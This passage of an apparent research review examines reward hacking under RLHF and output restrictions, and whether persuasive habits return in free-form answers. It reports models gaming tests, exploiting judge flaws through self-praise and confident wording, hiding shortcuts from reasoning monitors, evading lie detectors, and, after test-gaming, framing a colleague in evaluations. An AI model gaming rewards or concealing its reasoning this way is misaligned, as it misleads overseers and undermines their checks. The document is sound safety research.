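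Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to a wrong answer with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. One of the five was the Skywork model from the length-penalty experiment. This supports the view that its grading could already be exploited through confident wording before anyone penalized length.

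One remedy works inside the reward model. It averages the model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, takes the difference as a direction, and removes the part of each activation that lies along it. The same procedure works for length and for the position of an answer among the options. It reduced these biases without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for flattery or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, which don't correspond to a single direction. When Lamparth and colleagues later tested the procedure by having reward models choose the best of several answers, quality improved with four of the five reward models and fell with the other.

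### Which flaw a policy finds next

A policy that loses one way to gain approval finds some of the remaining ways faster than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a model judge to see how long a policy would take to exploit them. Each version of the judge graded answers normally, then added half a point if the answer had a particular feature: a set of words, a format, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model against each version, on general instructions and on health questions.

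The policy learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in the policy's normal writing for training to reinforce it. On health questions, the policy scored 36.1 on a standard benchmark after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted flaw.

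Policies began exploiting a flaw sooner when the feature it rewarded had been more common in good answers early in training. On general instructions, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Only a few combinations support this pattern, but it makes sense because training reinforces whatever accompanies success.

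If the pattern holds more widely, a policy under a restriction will tend to shift toward flaws that resemble quality. Confident wording is a likely example, since people and models usually sound surer when they are right. Such flaws are also the hardest to penalize without lowering the scores of honest answers.

### A cap that hid the excess from the reward

The cases so far involve penalties or corrections, but a hard limit can also go wrong. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform, using the last video the person watched to guess what they want. Each rewrite can be at most 30 tokens long. The platform's own relevance model provides the reward, which is higher when a rewrite matches the videos people went on to click better than it matches the videos they ignored.

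During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them ran into the cap, while the reward kept improving. The developers found two causes. Within the cap, the policy had learned to hedge by naming several things the person might want. The relevance model slightly favoured shared words, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones, so naming more topics raised the score. Beyond the cap, extra text carried no penalty, because the system cut each rewrite to 30 tokens before scoring it.

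The developers added a penalty with a part for each cause:

reward = original reward × min(25/L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c,

where L is the length in tokens and c is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that fills all 30 tokens and hits the cap loses about 3% of its reward. That is a small amount, but the policy learns by comparing the two best and two worst of 30 candidates, so small differences can affect which rewrites it imitates.

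The test compared versions trained with and without the penalty on the same week of data, then evaluated on the following week. The penalty reduced the average length of rewrites from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share that hit the cap from 82% to 38%. Relevance to the clicked videos also improved, from 0.374 to 0.394, so the hedges had not been helping.

No person read these rewrites, but the same thing could happen with a human evaluator. If a filter cuts every answer to fifty words before anyone grades it, training gives the policy no incentive to finish its argument within fifty words or to put the most important caveat near the start. The grade has to depend on what the filter removed, or at least on whether it removed anything.

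The developers caught the problem because they were watching measures that were not part of the reward. They now retrain the model every week and replace the live version only if the reward improves and four other measures, including length, stay within set bounds. Over five months they rejected four of 20 candidates, three of them only because of the other measures. But length and truncation are now part of the reward, so training pushes the policy to keep them low, and they will be less useful as warnings of a new problem.

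### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

A restriction on content can also teach a policy to conceal what the rule was meant to stop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements.

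During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures allow a rough calculation. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. If a 26% increase in the signs means 126 shortcuts at the end, it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

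In a comparable run after Google removed this access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open, but not that it made the model cheat more, since shortcuts may become more common during training anyway. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Banning rhetoric in the final answer removes something that could mislead the evaluator, whereas banning any mention of shortcuts in the reasoning removes evidence the evaluator could have used. The earlier suggestion of giving the evaluator a restricted answer and having someone else inspect the reasoning therefore works only if the inspection doesn't affect the reward. Keeping them separate also requires care in practice, since a mistake in the set-up was enough to connect them here.

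### Lie detectors that only help with labelling

Learned detectors do better when they are kept out of the reward. In the July 2026 experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the detector is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations at the end of an answer. Before training begins, it is run on a fixed set of paired answers, one true and one deceptive. Answers it flags go to a careful evaluator who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheaper evaluator who usually prefers the lie. Both evaluators are simulated, and their choices are then used in RLHF as usual.

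A truthful answer earns 1 point, a lie that the detector flags earns −1, and a lie that it misses earns 2. With a detection rate of t, the average lie therefore earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the truth earns once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a policy doesn't have to tell average lies. If it can find a kind of lie that the detector nearly always misses, it can earn close to 2 points each time.

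Larger models produced less undetected deception. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. When the detection rate was at least 90%, the larger models had less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before it. The method also worked without the careful evaluator. Rejecting every flagged answer left about 10–20% undetected deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, much the same as with the evaluator.

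In one example, a deceptive answer got past the detector. An activist asked how preparations for a protest were going, and the assistant had information that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. The detector scored an answer that hid the leak and praised the team's strong position as almost certainly deceptive, but it gave only 0.0009 to one that hid the leak and talked about police patrols and counter-protesters. The smallest Qwen model used a different shortcut, opening nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of those answers were true, but the policy seems to have learned that sounding like a confession is rewarded.

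Detectors did much worse on unfamiliar material. On data like their training data, they flagged fewer than 3% of true answers at a 90% detection rate, except in the smallest models. With Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30%. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the true ones at high detection rates. Rejecting flagged answers didn't increase deception even when the detector flagged many true answers. But Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure whether the model being trained became less useful, which may well happen if it loses reward for half of its true answers.

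Some of the success may also come from conditions that a developer can't count on. The policy stayed close to its starting point, and larger models were less deceptive to begin with, but their reward models became better at learning the cheap evaluator's preference for undetected lies when detection rates were 80% or lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other experiments in which models learned to evade detectors that were part of the reward, although in one case strong limits on how far the policy could move prevented this.

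### Limits that are hardest to game

A policy has the least room to game a limit that its output can't change. Examples are a list of options fixed in advance, a mask in the decoder, a theorem statement written by someone else, and checks chosen at random after the answer is complete. A penalty is weaker because a persuasive enough answer can gain more reward than the penalty removes. A detector inside the reward is weaker still, because training can teach the policy wording that the detector misses.

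The policy could not influence the 30-token cap on search queries either, but it still exploited the cap, because hedges that fit within 30 tokens earned more reward. A fixed limit therefore also needs to set a requirement that an answer cannot offset by other means. In the worked example, the reward is a sum, so one unit of flattery makes up for two units of missing quality. If an answer earned nothing unless it passed a check, flattery could not make up for failing it.

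In the lease example, the restriction would meet this condition if the policy had to state the number of days' notice and software compared that number with clause 9, because only "sixty" would pass. The policy could still leave out an exception elsewhere in the lease.

Many useful answers have no equivalent of that number, but a developer can still fix their length and options in advance, keep detectors out of the reward, and compare trained policies on several flaws that the reward doesn't penalize. These steps make substitution easier to notice but don't prevent it.

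## Whether persuasive habits limited in training return in free-form answers

A developer may restrict a model's answers during training and then release the model to write letters, reports and advice in ordinary prose. In the lease example, the model might have answered only "yes" or "no" in training. Once users ask it to explain the lease, nothing stops it from appealing to the experienced letting agent again.

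Training under a decoder mask gives no direct information about free-form prose, because the model never writes any for evaluators to grade. But the model uses the same weights for restricted and free-form answers, so training on one kind can change the other. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

### Three possibilities

A persuasive habit may stay weak in free-form answers because training never rewarded it. Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers became convincing only after training on approval. A model trained for approval under tight output limits would have had little chance to learn the same skill.

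A model may already have persuasive habits before training with restricted outputs begins. Pretraining text contains many advertisements, legal briefs and forum arguments, and many starting models have already been through RLHF. In that case, the restrictions would hide the habits without weakening them, and the model's free-form answers would be as persuasive as before.

A model may learn to avoid rhetoric only in the restricted format. Suppose a developer penalizes rhetoric in answers to prompts that ask for fifty words. A model that avoids rhetoric everywhere would earn the same reward in training as one that avoids it only when a prompt asks for fifty words.

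One test that helps distinguish these explanations keeps the wording and layout of the training prompts but changes the requested length from fifty words to 400. The table shows how much false acceptance to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Starting model, free prose | Trained model, free prose | Trained model, training-style prompt, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak habit that training never rewarded | Low | Low | Low |
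| Strong habit left from earlier training | High | High | High |
| Restraint tied to the format | High | High | Low |

Free-form answers could also become worse than they were before training if the model learns a persuasive habit that fits within the limit, such as inventing a statistic, which takes only a few words. When Wei and colleagues trained models to persuade a juror about historical trials, the models also fabricated far more in two settings outside their training, a house showing and a discussion of nutrition. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in those settings.

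### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on approval under an output restriction and then measured how well its free prose persuades people. Such an experiment could start from one model and train three copies on the same questions:

| Copy | Reward | Answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Evaluators' approval | Free prose |
| Restricted | Evaluators' approval | At most fifty words |
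| Control | Correctness | At most fifty words |

The starting model and all three copies would then answer new questions in free prose, and people would accept or reject each answer without knowing which model had written it. The control is necessary because practice at writing fifty-word answers might change a model's prose regardless of the reward. If the restricted copy misled people more often than the control did, rewarding approval would be the likely cause.

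The limit's effect is the difference between the increases in false acceptance with the unrestricted and restricted copies. If false acceptance rose from 41% to 65% with the unrestricted copy, as it did on QuALITY, but only to 46% with the restricted copy, the limit would have prevented 19 points of the 24-point increase, even though the answers were written without it.

Distinguishing a 40% rate from a 50% rate would take nearly 400 independent judgments of wrong answers for each model. The researchers would also need several training runs per copy, since models trained with only a different random seed can behave differently. The copies might also get different questions wrong. Assigning them the same wrong answers to defend, as in consultancy, would make the comparison fairer, but it would measure what a model can do when told to persuade rather than what it does by habit.

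The nearest existing experiment is small. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to match the spread of people's answers to opinion polls and to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. Poll answers were single letters, and game answers were a few words. On other tasks, the model trained on the game stayed coherent but lost its creative ability. Training on very short answers can therefore change longer writing in unintended ways. However, Jo trained the model to imitate human answers rather than to win approval, and did not measure persuasion.

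### How persuasive ordinary answers already are

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) provides evidence on how strong persuasive habits are before any restriction. It simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice, with opening questions taken from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Another model then labelled which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply used.

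At least one persuasive technique appeared in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Appeals to logic were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The models' figure rose only to 77.4% when the researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The list of techniques includes logic and evidence, so the honest answer about clause 9 would probably count as persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades. The users were simulated, and because almost every reply meets the measure, it can't show which ones would mislead someone.

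The differences between topics and models are more informative. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than the average model, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. The researchers see these differences as a sign that training shapes persuasive habits. The audit can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but a developer who starts from a model like these can't assume it has few persuasive habits that could return.

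### Safety results that change with the format

Safety researchers have studied for several years whether a habit seen in one format predicts behaviour in another. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that common models averaged 94.94% on published safety tests with open-ended questions but only 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. They suspected that the models had memorized the style of a safe answer without learning what made it safe.

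In one test, researchers wrote matching open-ended and multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned two models on safe answers to the open-ended versions. Both models then scored 100% on the open-ended versions. On the multiple-choice versions, one model's score rose from 17% to 29% and the other's fell from 11% to 7%, so the safe behaviour carried over very little between formats.

Current models still show such gaps. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions in both formats.

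| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deferring to the user's view | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The gap between multiple-choice and free-form answers was largest on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, ranging from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because software scored the multiple-choice answers by the letter chosen, while a model judged the prose. Gringras doesn't treat the gap as a difference in the models' underlying safety. The multiple-choice format also gives the model the flattering answer, which it would otherwise have to generate.

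Forced choice can weaken refusals too. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful and none allowed a refusal. On the Chinese versions, GPT-4o gave harmful help in 1% of cases when the question was open-ended and in 31% when it had to choose an option and explain why. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 0% to 72%. In many models, refusals partly recovered when the prompt required more writing. Qwen3-Max's rate of harmful help fell from 65.7% to 20.3% when it also had to describe a concrete procedure, perhaps because spelling out the harm made it easier to recognize. The recovery was much weaker on questions that other models had written.

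In these results, free prose looks like the safer format, contrary to what the worry about persuasion would predict. But developers do much of their safety training on conversations, so models may behave best in prose because they were trained in it. For a policy trained under an output restriction, free prose would be the unfamiliar format.

The effect of a format also varies by model. In one set-up that Gringras tested, software split each question among several calls to the model. Most of the calls left out the answer options, and the model chose an option in the final call. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower than when it answered directly, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The position of an instruction can matter too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) moved a request for a concise answer from the user's objection to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B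 then gave in to the objection about five percentage points less often, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

### What carries over from restricted training

Those comparisons mostly test finished models in different formats. Experiments that train in one format and test in another address the question more directly, but most of them measure accuracy.

Reasoning learned in restricted formats seems to carry over fairly well to free-form answers. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) trained models on hard problems rewritten as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, then tested them on the original open-ended versions. Accuracy was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with blanks, so models learned more from formats that revealed less about the answer. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) compared two models trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of question. The one that had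 to write out its final answer scored 51% on free-form questions, and the one that gave only a letter scored 41%. Both had reasoned freely before answering, so the difference came from the form of the final answer.

If persuasive habits carry over more between similar output formats, training a model under a fifty-word limit would affect its free-form answers, for better or worse, more than training it to answer only yes or no, because a model limited to yes or no gets almost no practice at anything like writing.

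In the most relevant training study on sycophancy, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model on true-or-false questions where the user pressed for a particular answer. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%. They did not measure whether the model also agreed less in open-ended conversation. An older study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), has a similar limitation because its training and tests all used one prompt layout.

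Some evidence suggests that the effects of training on restricted outputs could carry over to free-form answers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts to find patterns in models' internal activations that go with agreeing or disagreeing. Adjusting the same patterns also changed free-form answers. On stories whose narrators were at fault but claimed innocence, the adjustment raised one Qwen model's share of honest answers from 57.9% to 87.0%. Agreement in the two formats therefore seems to depend partly on the same patterns, and training that changed them under a restriction could also affect prose. However, each test used only 30 examples, and ordinary training might not change these shared patterns.

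### Habits tied to a prompt's appearance

The best evidence that a model can learn to behave differently depending on format comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad output leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

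Dubiński and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time, although the template asked for nothing harmful.

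Helpful conversations worked much better when GPT-4o trained on them after the insecure code rather than alongside it. After 10,000 of these conversations, the rate under the template was 0.41%, which is low but still above the rate of zero before any of this training.

In these experiments, the bad behaviour appeared with an unusual format but not in ordinary prose. A policy trained under an output restriction might show the opposite pattern, with persuasion appearing in ordinary prose but not in the restricted format. More users would then encounter the problem, since most of them ask for prose. But the developer would also find it more easily, because they know which format the training left out.

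In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests could be gamed. Models that learned to game the tests also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Further training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in evaluations where the model acted as an agent.

Later work suggests that misalignment spreads this broadly less often than the first reports implied. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the possible cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to game the tests in most settings. The wider misalignment was inconsistent. One of the worst models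 framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one evaluation but misbehaved in under 6% on each of the other three reported for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. They note that the original figure of 20% came from eight questions picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had already learned the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

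None of these experiments trained a model under an output restriction or measured persuasion. Most also used supervised fine-tuning on text the model had not written, whereas RLHF trains a policy on its own answers, which may weaken the link between the learned behavior and a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt later came with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Output restrictions could realistically produce restraint that is tied to the format, but nobody knows how often this would happen.

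### Keeping the limit, mixing formats and testing

The simplest remedy is to keep the limit after release, so that the model can't use any persuasive habits that survive in free prose. This suits a narrow product, such as a tool that returns "No" and the text of clause 9. The permitted answers should include a way to decline. In forced-choice experiments by Chen and colleagues, adding an explicit refusal option or a safety instruction cut harmful answers to near zero for several of the stronger models.

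Most users would not accept a general assistant that couldn't write prose. A developer could pass the restricted answer to a second model that writes it up for the user. The second model's habits would then matter rather than the first's, but it would have only the answer and the clause to work from, and its developer wouldn't need to train it on evaluators' approval.

Another remedy is to include free-form answers in the training. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open-ended. Training on all four raised the share of questions that one nine-billion-parameter model could answer in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Training on multiple choice alone mostly improved multiple-choice scores. Rewriting about 30% of the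 questions often produced most of the gain. On safety, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found that adding multiple-choice training made five models behave more consistently across multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

Mixing free-form answers into restricted training is harder when the aim is to limit persuasion, because someone has to grade those answers. If ordinary evaluators grade them, they see the material the restriction was meant to keep from them, and the policy can again learn to exploit their approval. The developer could instead use free-form questions with known answers and reward only correctness, or assign the grading to people with more time and access to the sources.

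The choice of free-form examples also matters. The harmless conversations that Dubiński and colleagues mixed in did not resemble the insecure code, and they hid the bad behaviour without removing it. Training on chats about recipes might do equally little to correct a policy that misleads people about leases. The free-form examples would need to include questions where a wrong answer could be persuasive, and a grader who would catch it.

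However the model was trained, the developer can test it in the format that users will see. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own safety test, since results from one model or set-up are a poor guide to results from another. Dubiński and colleagues warn that testers who don't know what was in the training data are unlikely to guess which cues bring out a hidden habit. With an output restriction, testers already know the main cue. They can run one test with the limit removed and another that keeps the training wording but allows longer answers, trying several phrasings of each.

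The test should measure how often people accept wrong answers, because counting persuasive techniques would flag nearly every reply. It should also include the starting model for comparison. If people accept wrong free-form answers as often as they did before training, the restriction left an old habit in place. If they accept them more often, the model learned something under the restriction that also works without it, and keeping the same restriction in the next round of training would not solve the problem.
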